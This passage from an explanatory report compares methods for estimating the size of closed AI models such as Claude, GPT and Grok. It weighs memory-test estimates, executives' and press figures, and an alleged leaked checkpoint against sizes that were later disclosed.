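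Individual models varied far more. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, which multiplies its estimated size by 12 although its parameter count is unchanged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points, probably because it refused more often, which cuts its estimated size to about a fifth. The gains were biggest on the middle tiers and disappeared on tier 7, as one would expect if reasoning only helps a model retrieve facts it has stored.

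Li's table of closed models shows whichever version scored higher. This is reasonable for measuring the most a model knows, but it raises the size estimates when the calibration line includes models without reasoning. In the revised paper, the choice makes little difference for Opus 4.6, which is estimated at 1.3 trillion parameters without reasoning and 1.6 trillion with it. In the paper's first version, the estimates were 2.4 and 5.3 trillion.

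### Completing *Alice in Wonderland*

In May 2026, Nikolić published a different test of memory, in which a model has to supply the word that follows a fragment of a famous text. Given "be or not to be that is the", for instance, a model that has memorised *Hamlet* should answer "question". The test needs neither factual questions nor an AI judge.

The test uses 37 texts that almost every developer will have included in its training data, such as the Bible, *Moby Dick* and the US Constitution. From each text Nikolić takes fragments of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, at 100 random positions. The model gets each fragment in five differently worded prompts and passes if it answers at least one correctly. With four obscure texts added for comparison, this comes to 123,000 prompts per model.

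The obscure texts help to separate memory from general skill at predicting words. Nikolić records a model's accuracy on each famous text at each length, both as measured and after subtracting its accuracy on the obscure texts. That gives 444 numbers per model. A standard technique called principal component analysis then combines them into one score, z, which is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. If size is the main reason why the models differ, z should track size. For 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the fitted curve is:

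**parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62 z)**

The curve's R² is 0.95, and when Nikolić left out one model at a time, every estimate was within a factor of two. He therefore takes half its estimate as a lower bound.

He gets another lower bound by comparing the target directly with each of the 19 dense models. A statistical test checks whether the target is consistently better across the 37 texts, and the bound is the size of the largest dense model that the target beats. In comparisons between dense models, about 90% of the test's positive results were correct. The published floor is the higher of the two bounds.

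The approach assumes that all the models saw the famous texts about equally often. Nikolić tested this by ranking the texts by how easily each model completes them. The rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.906. But similar rankings don't rule out a difference that affects all the texts. If one developer removed repeated copies of documents more thoroughly than others, its model would be less accurate on every classic, but the ranking might not change.

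### Floors for models of known size

Nikolić calibrated only on dense models because an MoE model uses just some of its parameters for each word. He then calculated floors for 16 open-weight MoE models. By his figures, none was above the true size, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of it. Five examples, with the sizes he lists, show the spread:

| Model | Total parameters | Floor | Share of total |
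|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 billion | 151 billion | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 670 billion | 405 billion | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 405 billion | 40% |
| Mistral Large, December 2025 | 675 billion | 143 billion | 21% |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1 trillion | 111 billion | 11% |

However, the listed size of WizardLM-2, 176 billion parameters, is wrong. It is 8 × 22 billion, which counts shared parameters more than once. The model is based on Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters in total, so the floor of 151 billion is slightly too high.

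A method that fails one time in ten could plausibly still produce 16 valid floors out of 16. The floors are also a poor guide to which of two MoE models is larger, since Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Pro are the same size but their floors differ by a factor of 3.6.

### GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6

Nikolić applied the test to 21 closed models. He left out models whose reasoning can't be turned off, because hidden reasoning could improve their guesses. He also left out some that were too expensive to test. GPT-5.5 is not among the 21, but several other models appear in both studies.

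In the next table, "curve" is Nikolić's estimate before he halves it. This unhalved figure is roughly the size of a dense model with the same memory for famous texts. Li's figures for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are from his paper, and the others come from putting the scores he reports into his revised equation.

| Model | Li, revised | Nikolić, floor | Nikolić, curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 111 billion | 122 billion |
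| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 111 billion | 163 billion |
| GPT-4o | 390 billion | 111 billion | 139 billion |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 245 billion | 9 billion | 17 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion | 433 billion | 866 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 billion | 405 billion | 572 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 billion | 49 billion | 99 billion |

For GPT-4.1, Li's estimate is 20 times Nikolić's floor of 111 billion parameters. The two are consistent, because a floor allows any larger size. But if GPT-4.1 is an MoE model and its floor is 11% to 86% of its size, the range Nikolić reports for the open-weight models, it has between about 130 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Li's 90% interval starts at 677 billion, so the two ranges overlap only between 677 billion and 1 trillion.

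For Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives a range of about 500 billion to 3.9 trillion parameters, which includes Li's figure of 1.3 trillion.

The two methods rank GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.6 in opposite orders. Li's estimate for GPT-4.1 is 1.7 times the one for Opus 4.6, while on Nikolić's curve Opus 4.6 is seven times as large as GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's tendency to guess probably explains part of the difference, since Li's estimate for it falls to 1.2 trillion parameters with a one-point penalty for wrong answers. Suppressed recall could explain the rest. Nikolić notes that a developer could suppress a model's recall of famous books for copyright reasons, which would make the model look too small. If OpenAI did this more than Anthropic, its models would have lower floors at the same size.

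Li's and Nikolić's results clearly contradict each other only on Sonnet 4. Nikolić's floor is eight times Li's estimate and well above the top of Li's 90% interval, about 160 billion. Nikolić's result is more believable because Sonnet 4 refused most of Li's hard questions. A model is less likely to refuse to complete a sentence from *Peter Pan*, and Nikolić asks for a best guess in one of his prompts. His curve also gives Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 almost the same size.

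For the older OpenAI models, these estimates can be compared with those from other methods. Li's first version put GPT-4o at 720 billion parameters, and the revised estimate of 390 billion is closer to the 200 billion that Erdil inferred from speed and price. The original GPT-4 scored 68.6%, which corresponds to about 620 billion parameters. This is a third of the leaked figure, although the 90% interval just reaches 2 trillion. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a lower bound of 9 billion parameters would rule out a dense model with 7 billion, the number of active parameters that Finlayson and colleagues thought likely.

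The floors don't support Nikolić's suggestion that OpenAI stopped making its models larger. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a floor of 111 billion parameters, which is the size of Cohere's Command A, one of the 19 dense models. All three beat Command A but not the next largest dense model, which has 124 billion. They would have the same floor even if their total sizes were very different.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published sizes for GPT-4.1 or Opus 4.6, so these models can't be used to check which of the two methods is more accurate. xAI has given figures for some of its Grok models, and a later section compares them with Li's estimates.

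### What survived the criticism

Sturgeon and Chan rejected Li's specific figures for the largest closed models but thought the basic idea was sound. In every variation they tried, newer open-weight models had not memorised more rare facts than older ones of the same size.

Progress in training is the main source of error when outsiders infer compute from ordinary benchmark scores. Li found that, for models of a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on his own questions rose by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even at the top of the confidence interval, 0.33 points a month, a year of progress would inflate a size estimate by only about 1.8x.

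Developers may decide that obscure facts aren't worth the capacity and train on more synthetic problems instead, which would make future models look smaller than they are. Hidden web search would make a model look larger. Li thinks models are unlikely to have used it so far, because none answers more than about 28% of tier 7.

Nikolić's work and *Predictable Confabulations* use different material to support the link between a model's size and how much it memorises, but neither tests Li's figure for GPT-5.5. No independent team appears to have repeated the estimate with a new set of questions.

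Other researchers can at least rescore the existing answers, because AIMS, a Stanford lab, has added the test to its public database and released the individual responses. Its *IKP* page lists all 1,400 questions, including those Li later removed, and counts refusals as wrong, so models that often refuse to answer will look small there too.

The questions also become less useful for new models as they circulate more widely. Li warns that scores will rise if the questions end up in training data. He recommends keeping them private, although the same paper announces their release. He proposes generating new questions from other entities in the same databases, which he says takes a few hours of computing.

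## Claude: a rival's claim, press figures and an alleged leaked checkpoint

Outsiders who measure Claude Opus disagree about its size, as the memory tests showed. In 2026, others gave figures without publishing any measurements. Elon Musk implied that Opus had 5 trillion parameters, the Financial Times published estimates of 5 and 8 trillion for newer Claude models, and an anonymous account uploaded 7.72 terabytes (TB) of files that it described as an unfinished Claude with 14 trillion parameters. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, so readers had to judge these claims mostly by their sources.

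### Musk on Sonnet and Opus

On 9 April 2026 Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, implied in a post that Sonnet had 1 trillion parameters and Opus 5 trillion. Those figures are exactly two and ten times 0.5 trillion, the size that NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026) gives for v8-small, the model running Grok that June, so Musk was probably thinking in rough ratios. If the true ratio for Opus was between eight and twelve, it would have 4 to 6 trillion parameters.

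Musk knows the size of Grok because his company trains it, but he has no such access to Claude. Engineers move between AI companies, so he may have heard Claude's size from someone who had worked at Anthropic. He could also have read an estimate online, or asked his own staff to work one out from Claude's speed and price. Outsiders can't tell which source he used, though a number from a former Anthropic engineer would deserve far more trust than one from the internet.

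Musk also had a reason to prefer a high figure, because a large Opus makes Grok look efficient. In June he wrote that early tests put Grok 4.5, built on a 1.5-trillion-parameter model, close to Opus or perhaps ahead of it. If Opus has 5 trillion parameters, that would mean xAI had nearly matched it with a model less than a third of its size. NDTV Profit noted that nobody had published independent benchmark results for Grok 4.5. Musk doesn't always disparage Anthropic, though. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes him as writing in July that "no company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable". This doesn't make his figures false, but he would have had little reason to check a high number that suited him.

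Musk didn't name versions either. He probably meant Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was still using as its point of comparison in late March. But his information may have been old. If Anthropic shrank Opus when it cut the price with version 4.5, a figure from someone who left Anthropic before then would be for a model that the company no longer sold as its best.

Thompson also puts Opus 4.6 at about 5 trillion, on a methods page dated the same month as Musk's post. His inputs include private contacts at AI companies, "credible rumours" and public remarks by executives. Musk's post would count as such a remark, so Thompson's figure may partly repeat it. Thompson says he grades a figure higher when independent signals agree, and he records a match with Li's memory test, which at first gave 5.3 trillion. Li has since cut that estimate to 1.6 trillion, so it no longer supports Thompson's figure.

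### The Financial Times's 8 and 5 trillion

On 7 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, and compared it with Anthropic's models. Palyekar's Reuters account, *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*, attributes the ByteDance figure to people with knowledge of the matter. It attributes the Claude figures, about 8 trillion parameters for Mythos 5 and about 5 trillion for Fable 5, only to "industry estimates". Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

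The Financial Times appears to have been the first to publish this pair of numbers, so readers can't tell who made the estimates or how. A different figure for Mythos, 10 trillion parameters, had been circulating since March. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World’s Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* traced that figure to the website Geeky Gadgets and found no announcement or technical paper from Anthropic to support it.

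The August figures also conflict with Anthropic's description of the two models. At their launch in June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model as Fable 5", with the safeguards lifted in some areas. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, likewise calls them identical apart from Fable's restrictions. Both cost $50 per million output tokens. If Anthropic's description is accurate, they have the same number of parameters, and at least one of the two estimates is wrong. The safeguards can't explain the gap, because they are separate AI systems that check requests to Fable. Counting them would make Fable the larger of the two.

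One possible explanation is a mix-up with Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic released in April at more than twice the price of Mythos 5. Someone who thought the price cut reflected a smaller model might have put Mythos Preview at 8 trillion parameters and its successor at 5 trillion, and the label "Mythos" could then have been attached to the wrong model. No evidence shows that this happened.

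The figures also fit poorly with Musk's. Together they would put both Opus and Fable 5 at 5 trillion parameters, but draft announcements that leaked from Anthropic in March described Fable's new tier as larger than Opus.

Other outlets repeated the estimates within a day, some with less attribution. Mint's *ByteDance reportedly pre-trains 10-trillion-parameter AI* kept both numbers and credited the Financial Times and its unnamed industry estimates. Воробьева (2026), in *ByteDance разработает ИИ-модель с 10 трлн параметров*, also kept both but credited only "industry estimates" and gave Reuters as the article's source. *字节跳动10万亿参数AI曝光 规模接近Mythos* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, gave about 8 trillion for "Mythos". It left out the version number and the figure for Fable, so its readers can't see the contradiction between the two. Someone searching for the size of Mythos would now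 find several articles in three languages that agree on 8 trillion, all based on one sentence in one newspaper.

### The Numbat files

Around 1 November 2026, an account named burner22 posted files on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Its page, *numbat*, presents them as a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model. The page lists about 14 trillion parameters, 114 layers and 1,224 experts, with each token going through 48 experts plus one that all tokens share. Training had supposedly reached step 1,830,000 of about 1.96 million. The page's Q&A includes a question about how the files were obtained, which burner22 answers: "Can't say more than what's already in the repo."

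Two days later a Chinese technology outlet ran 新智元's *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026), whose headline states as fact that a 14-trillion-parameter Anthropic model has leaked. Well into the article, 新智元 concedes that nobody has independently verified the files. The page names two published techniques, although 新智元 suggests that the architecture is Anthropic's secret recipe. Gated DeltaNet replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a fixed-size summary, and multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, compresses that record.

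The design is plausible. Each token uses 49 of 1,225 experts, or 4%, so if the experts hold nearly all the parameters, about 560 billion parameters are active. Training on 50 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a twentieth of what Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could have done in 90 days. Gated DeltaNet would also help explain Epoch AI's finding that Claude's processing time grows almost linearly with prompt length. But anyone inventing a Claude model could have looked up the same facts.

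### 14 trillion or 6.8 trillion?

Hugging Face displays 6.8 trillion parameters for Numbat, less than half the number burner22 claims. The gap looks like a forger's mistake, but the way the files store numbers could explain it.

The files use NVFP4, an Nvidia format that stores each parameter in four bits. Four bits can hold a code from 0 to 15, so an eight-bit byte holds two codes. The codes 3 and 10, for instance, are stored as 3 × 16 + 10 = 58. Software that doesn't account for the packing reads the byte as the single number 58 and counts one parameter instead of two. The site lists one of Numbat's number types as U8, which means one-byte whole numbers.

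Twice 6.8 trillion is 13.6 trillion, close to the claimed 14. The size of the files allows a second check, because NVFP4 also stores a one-byte scale for every 16 parameters to show how large the values in that group are:

| Part of the files | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Packed parameters | 13.6 trillion × ½ byte | 6.80 TB |
| Scales | 13.6 trillion ÷ 16 × 1 byte | 0.85 TB |
| Left over for parts stored at higher precision | 7.72 − 6.80 − 0.85 | 0.07 TB |

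The sizes fit well if the site leaves the scales out of its count. If it counts each scale as a parameter, the same 6.8 trillion and 7.72 TB imply a larger share of two-byte numbers and a total of about 11 trillion, which would be a modest but real discrepancy.

Either way, the files could be genuine despite the gap between 14 and 6.8. They could also be fake even though the sizes agree, because random numbers take up as much space as trained ones. Hugging Face also hosts The Society for Ridiculous Models' *vacuum-16t*, whose tags include "joke" and "record".

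### What burner22 offers as proof

Burner22 cites the name "numbat" as evidence under the heading "Why believe this?". Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026, and according to burner22 a comment in it read "Remove this section when we launch numbat." But people copied that code widely at the time, so a forger could have found the name there without any inside knowledge.

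The page also stresses that the files are internally consistent. For example, every scale decodes properly and the file sizes match the index. Standard software would produce the same consistency from random numbers, so these checks show only that the files are in a valid format.

Burner22 explains the 4-bit format by saying that Anthropic's evaluation team shrinks each checkpoint to run it on Trainium2, Amazon's chip. That format, NVFP4, was designed for Nvidia's chips, so it would be a strange choice for Amazon's hardware, although a team could convert the numbers when loading them.

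Inspecting the weights wouldn't settle anything. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* points out that even a specialist would struggle to tell from a model's raw weights what sort of model it is.

### Random numbers in real models

Sceptics have claimed that parts of the Numbat files match the output of a random-number generator. The files would be worthless if most of their contents matched, but genuine models also contain such parts. Developers fill a model with random numbers before training, and training leaves some of them unchanged, such as the rows for tokens that don't occur in the training text.

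Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, used these leftovers in November 2026 to study which chips Chinese developers had used. Kasanmascheff explains in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that the generator starts from a number called the seed. The same seed and settings always give the same sequence, but chips with different numbers of processing units put its values in different places. DePue recovered the seed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit on an Nvidia B300. When he changed the seed by one, the matches disappeared.

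Another article on the work, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), adds that 16 of the remaining rows correlated strongly with the generated values and that training had partly changed the last eight. In the older DeepSeek-V3, all 57,344 surviving values matched on an H100. Both are working models, so a partial match in Numbat wouldn't prove it is a fake.

The model was never trained if the parts that still match their starting values include the row for a common word such as "the", or whole experts throughout the network. The test still works in the 4-bit format if the tester rounds the generated numbers in the same way. A single match would mean little because the format has only 16 codes. But even if each value had a one-in-five chance of matching by luck, 100 in a row would match only about once in 10⁷⁰ attempts.

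### Tests that would settle it

Some tests need only a few of the files. In a trained model, the rows for related words such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" are more alike than those for unrelated words. The singular values of a trained matrix also differ from those of a random one, usually because a few directions have become much stronger than the rest. If Numbat had neither feature, it would almost certainly be noise.

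Running the model would be more convincing. Its vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, so a model that guessed evenly among them would have a loss of ln(131,072), or about 11.8. A well-trained model should score around 2 on ordinary text. The test is stricter because Burner22 includes the log of the last 400 or so training steps and a set of evaluation results, and anyone who runs the weights should get similar numbers.

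A patient tester could measure the model's loss on a few pages of text with a single H100. The files average 68 gigabytes per layer, which fits in the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, so it could load and run the layers one after another. That would be far too slow for a chatbot but fast enough for this test. Burner22 says that it takes about 85 Trainium2 chips just to hold all the weights at once, which may have put people off. Downloading the 7.72 TB takes about 17 hours at one gigabit per second. The test requires all 772 files, and burner22 says on the page only that "They're all uploading."

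A good score would prove that somebody had trained the weights, but not that Anthropic had. A forger could take an open-weight model, copy its experts several times and adjust the routing so the copies together gave the same answers as the original. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so five copies would make exactly 14 trillion. A tester would compare the experts with one another and with those of public models to rule this out.

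Linking the files to Anthropic is the hardest part. Checking the signatures described in the section on GPT-3.5 Turbo requires outputs that Anthropic's API doesn't provide. The tokeniser, the file that defines how text splits into tokens, is a weak clue because Anthropic changes it between models. If a later Claude gave the same wrong answers to rare questions as Numbat, that would be good evidence of a shared origin, but this test would work only if Anthropic had built the released model from this training run. Anthropic could settle the matter quickly by comparing the files with its own.

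It doesn't appear to have commented publicly, and nobody seems to have published a full run of the model, so the matter remains unresolved. The page recorded 5,846 downloads in a month.

### How to grade a leak

Anthropic reacted very differently to a real leak in March 2026. Techzine's *Details leak on Anthropic's "step-change" Mythos model* reports that two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found nearly 3,000 unpublished files that Anthropic's website system had left open to the public. Fortune reviewed the documents and alerted Anthropic, which closed public access, blamed "human error" and confirmed that it was testing a new model.

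That leak contained no parameter count. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the drafts said only that the model was larger than Opus and very expensive to serve. It is still the best evidence about the size of Mythos, as a comparison of the four cases shows:

| | Mythos drafts (March) | Musk (April) | Financial Times (August) | Numbat (November) |
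|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Files from Anthropic's own system | Unknown | Unknown | Claimed but not explained |
| Motive | Reporting a security fault | Sells a competing model | Wanted a comparison for ByteDance | Unknown |
| Specific detail | Name, tier and rank by size | Two round numbers, no versions | Two round numbers for what Anthropic calls one model | Layers, experts, training step and weights |
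| Independent sources | Fortune and Anthropic itself | None clearly independent | None found | None |
| Checkable consequences | Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April at a high price | None unless Anthropic publishes a count | None unless Anthropic publishes a count | Anyone with the files can test them |

Numbat has by far the most detail and the least support. As with the leaked description of GPT-4, such detail is easy to invent, and it is useful mainly when outsiders can test it.

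A more careful way to weigh evidence is to ask how much likelier it would be if the leak were genuine than if someone had made it up:

**odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if genuine ÷ chance of the evidence if invented)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one genuine anonymous upload of this kind for every 1,000 fakes. The codename barely changes those odds, because a careful forger would have used it too. If someone ran the weights and reproduced the loss in the training log, that result might be 100 times likelier with genuine files than with fake ones, which would raise the odds to 1 to 10. Confirmation from Anthropic would outweigh all the other evidence, because it would be almost impossible to explain if the files were fake.

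The calculation for Musk's post depends on how often he would publish a rival's size without good information, which nobody outside xAI can estimate well. If he would publish half the time without good information and always with it, the post only doubles the odds that he had it.

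## How the estimates compare with figures that later became public

Musk's figures for Claude deserve little weight, but he is a first-hand source on Grok because his company trains it. At an investment conference in November 2025, he said that Grok 5, then in training, would have 6 trillion parameters. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that this would be double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which puts both at 3 trillion. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that xAI had given no parameter counts when it launched Grok 3. Musk puts Grok 4.20, a later and smaller model, at 0.5 trillion.

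A chief executive's statement is weaker evidence than released weights, whose parameters anyone can count. Musk's figures are round, and each made xAI look good when he gave it. In November he was promoting xAI to investors, and a bigger model sounded better. By April 2026 he was comparing Grok with Claude, and a smaller Grok made xAI look efficient. If he skewed both figures in xAI's favor, Grok 3 and Grok 4 have fewer than 3 trillion parameters and Grok 4.20 has more than 0.5 trillion. There is no evidence that he did, but nobody outside xAI can check.

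OpenAI's confirmation of the widths that Carlini and colleagues measured is also a company's own statement, but it is more credible because OpenAI gained nothing by telling the researchers that their attack had worked.

### Estimates beside disclosed figures

| Model | Estimate | Route | Disclosed figure | Which came first? | Fold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 350 million parameters | Benchmark scores | Width that fits only the 350-million model | Estimate | 1.0x |
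| Babbage | 1.3 billion parameters | Benchmark scores | Width that fits only the 1.3-billion model | Estimate | 1.0x |
| babbage-002 | Width 1,536 | API outputs | OpenAI confirmed it | Estimate | 1.0x |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions | Widths, unpublished | API outputs | OpenAI confirmed them | Estimate | 1.0x |
| Grok 3 | 2.1 trillion parameters | Obscure facts | 3 trillion (Musk) | Disclosure | 1.4x too low |
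| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion parameters | Obscure facts | 3 trillion (Musk) | Disclosure | 1.5x too low |
| Grok 4.20 | 689 billion parameters | Obscure facts | 0.5 trillion (Musk) | Disclosure | 1.4x too high |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 296 billion parameters | Obscure facts | 1 trillion | Disclosure | 3.4x too low |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 152 billion parameters | Obscure facts | 670 billion (released weights) | Disclosure | 4.4x too low |

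The estimates based on obscure facts come from Li's revised paper, except those for the last two models, which come from putting his scores into his equation.

Only the OpenAI rows contain real forecasts. In 2021, Gao matched Ada and Babbage to published sizes, and the widths confirmed about three years later supported his matches. His task was unusually easy because he only had to choose among eight sizes.

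Musk had given all three Grok figures before Li published his revised estimates. Li doesn't seem to have used them, since he leaves the Grok sizes blank in his results and fits his line to open-weight models. But when he chose his final scoring rule, he could have checked which rule came closest to Musk's numbers. There is no sign that he tuned the rule to fit Grok, but the timing makes the comparison less convincing than a forecast. His estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 could be tested as a forecast if OpenAI published the number.

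### How impressive are the Grok results?

All three of Musk's figures are well inside Li's 90% intervals, but those intervals are wide. They run from 215 billion to 2.2 trillion parameters for Grok 4.20, and from 619 billion to 6.3 trillion for Grok 4. Someone who guessed 1 trillion for every large model would have been off by factors of 3, 3 and 2. Li's errors were smaller, and close to the 1.48x median from his tests on open-weight models.

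The method also gives Grok 3 and Grok 4 nearly the same score, 76.8% and 76.6%, as expected if they are the same size. It correctly estimates that Grok 4.20 is smaller. Grok 4 is six times as large as Grok 4.20 by Musk's figures and about three times as large by Li's. Errors of 1.4x or 1.5x are normal for this method and can explain the difference, though the true ratio could also lie between the two if Musk overstated Grok 4's size and understated Grok 4.20's.

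The same models also show why a few good matches can't validate a method. Sturgeon and Chan's *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) gives the Grok 4.20 results from the first version of Li's paper:

| Model | First version | Revised version | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 2.1 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 3 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 3.2 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 3 trillion |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 110 billion | 689 billion | 0.5 trillion |
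| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 540 billion | about 460 billion | 0.5 trillion |

If we take the higher-scoring mode, as Li did, the first version's errors are 1.4x, 1.1x and 1.1x. The first version, which its author withdrew, therefore matches Musk's figures better than the corrected version does, though probably by luck. With reasoning turned off, the first version's estimate for Grok 4.20 was 4.5 times too low.

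### Two misses and some large open models

Li's results list no size for DeepSeek-V3.1 or Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, so his paper reports no error for either. He may have excluded them as outliers. Nikolić lists sizes for both, and both are outside Li's 90% interval, though MiMo-V2-Pro is only just outside. Counting the three Grok models, two of five results are outside an interval that should miss one time in ten. That would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so it is only a mild reason to doubt the interval.

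Li's line gives 642 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3 but only 152 billion for DeepSeek-V3.1, although both have about 671 billion. The second estimate is lower because V3.1 scores ten points lower. The two models give many of the same wrong answers to rare questions, which suggests to Li that DeepSeek continued training the same model. The estimate for Claude Opus falls somewhat more between versions 4.6 and 4.8, but the DeepSeek case shows that an estimate can drop a lot with no change in size.

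The method does better on most of the large models whose size Li lists. His table has 16 predictions for models with at least 500 billion parameters, counting reasoning modes separately, and 14 of them are within a factor of two of the listed size. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning is almost nine times too small. The estimate for a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 that another developer had trained further is 8 billion parameters, more than eighty times too small. Most of these models were also used to fit the line, which makes the agreement look a little better than it is.

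The new scoring rule greatly reduced one of the worst errors from the first version. The estimate for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron fell from 490 billion to 86 billion. The estimate for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, improved only from 18 billion to 35 billion.

### What xAI's released weights could settle

xAI released the weights of Grok-1, an MoE model with 314 billion parameters, in March 2024 and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025. These are the only Grok sizes that don't depend on Musk's word. But Li's five xAI results are for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 3 Mini and the two modes of Grok 4.20, so none of them has a size that outsiders can count.

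Running Li's questions on Grok 2.5 would show whether xAI's training data, or how often its models guess or refuse to answer, pushes the estimates up or down. The estimates for later Grok models could then be corrected. Grok-1 would be less suitable because xAI released a version that had not been tuned for conversation, and an untuned model may continue a question instead of answering it.

Released weights aren't enough to check an estimate of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and checking that would require both the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. An outsider can count the parameters in the weight files, but the files don't record how many tokens xAI used.

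Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 3's compute can't be cleanly tested either. Epoch AI based it partly on statements by xAI and Musk, so their other statements are not a fully independent check.

### Company filings

Denain and Wu used filings from MiniMax and Z.ai, which give total spending on research and development compute but not the compute for each model.

A company's total spending can still rule out a claim that is much too high. MiniMax spent $141 million on cloud services over a year. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 15–35% utilisation. At those rates, $141 million buys between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit numbers. MiniMax therefore couldn't have paid to train one model with 10²⁷ FLOP in that period, but the filing doesn't help in choosing between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, because MiniMax could have paid for either.

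Z.ai's total is less useful as an upper limit because its filing covers fees for outside computing services, while Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment. Denain and Wu think most of its training ran on rented services, but the filing leaves out what Z.ai spent on its own hardware for research.

The filings also provide a weak test of Epoch AI's compute estimates. If the estimated cost of the final runs had exceeded a company's whole budget, some of the estimates would have been wrong. The estimated cost was less than a quarter of the budget at both companies, so the estimates pass, but MiniMax's would still pass even if they were all three times too high.

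Denain and Wu wrote in March 2026 that OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic might go public soon and disclose more. If their filings follow the same pattern, they will narrow the range of plausible estimates for the compute used for GPT and Claude but won't reveal any model's size. Court exhibits could contain more specific figures, but none appears to have established the size of a leading closed model yet.

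### One name, several models

An estimate can look wrong because the disclosed figure is for a different model. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 launched in full-size and smaller versions, each with and without reasoning. Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters presumably refers to the full-size version. Li's equation gives about 200 billion for Grok 3 Mini, and comparing that with Musk's figure would wrongly suggest a 15-fold error.

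The GPT-5 name covers an even wider range of sizes. Li's scores imply 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-5, 93 billion for GPT-5 Mini and 23 billion for GPT-5 Nano. The smaller two often refuse to answer, so their true sizes are probably larger, but a single figure for "the size of GPT-5" could still be wrong by more than tenfold for one of the three models.

Similarly, models with close version numbers may not be the same size. Li found that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine rare questions they both got wrong, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as a further round of training on the same model. From GPT-5 to 5.1, and at each later step he tested up to 5.4, the wrong answers matched on fewer than one in ten such questions. If OpenAI published GPT-5's size, outsiders couldn't safely assume that GPT-5.4 was the same size.

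The Grok 4.20 comparison has this weakness too. The 0.5 trillion figure is for v8-small, so the 1.4x error in the table is meaningful only if v8-small is the model Li tested as Grok 4.20.

### Copies that look like agreement

Li's results table lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, in the column for published sizes of open-weight models. OpenAI has never published that number, which almost certainly comes from the 2023 leak or from someone who repeated it. Li gives no prediction beside it and doesn't seem to have calibrated on it, but a reader who downloads the table could easily mistake it for a disclosed figure.

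Li's method puts GPT-4 at about 620 billion parameters, 2.9x below the leaked 1.8 trillion, but this doesn't show that the method underestimates GPT-4, because both figures are estimates and either could be wrong. Adding GPT-4 to the calibration set at 1.8 trillion would move the fitted line closer to the leak, which would make a measurement appear to support the leak. With 93 other models in the set the effect would be small, but it would grow if analysts added other leaked sizes in the same way.

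Combining two estimates improves accuracy only if the second isn't a copy of the first. Suppose two independent estimates each have a 90% chance of being within 3x of the true value. Their errors partly cancel, so their geometric mean (the square root of their product) has a 90% chance of being within about 2.2x. If the second estimate copies the first, the range is still 3x, although two people seem to agree. This may have happened with Microsoft's and Erdil's figures for GPT-4o.

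Sturgeon and Chan's estimates are not fully independent of Li's, because they use the answers that Li collected from the models. Any error in those answers affects both sets of estimates, even where they agree on a model's size. Their work tests Li's calculations well, but it doesn't include new measurements of the models.

### The routes compared

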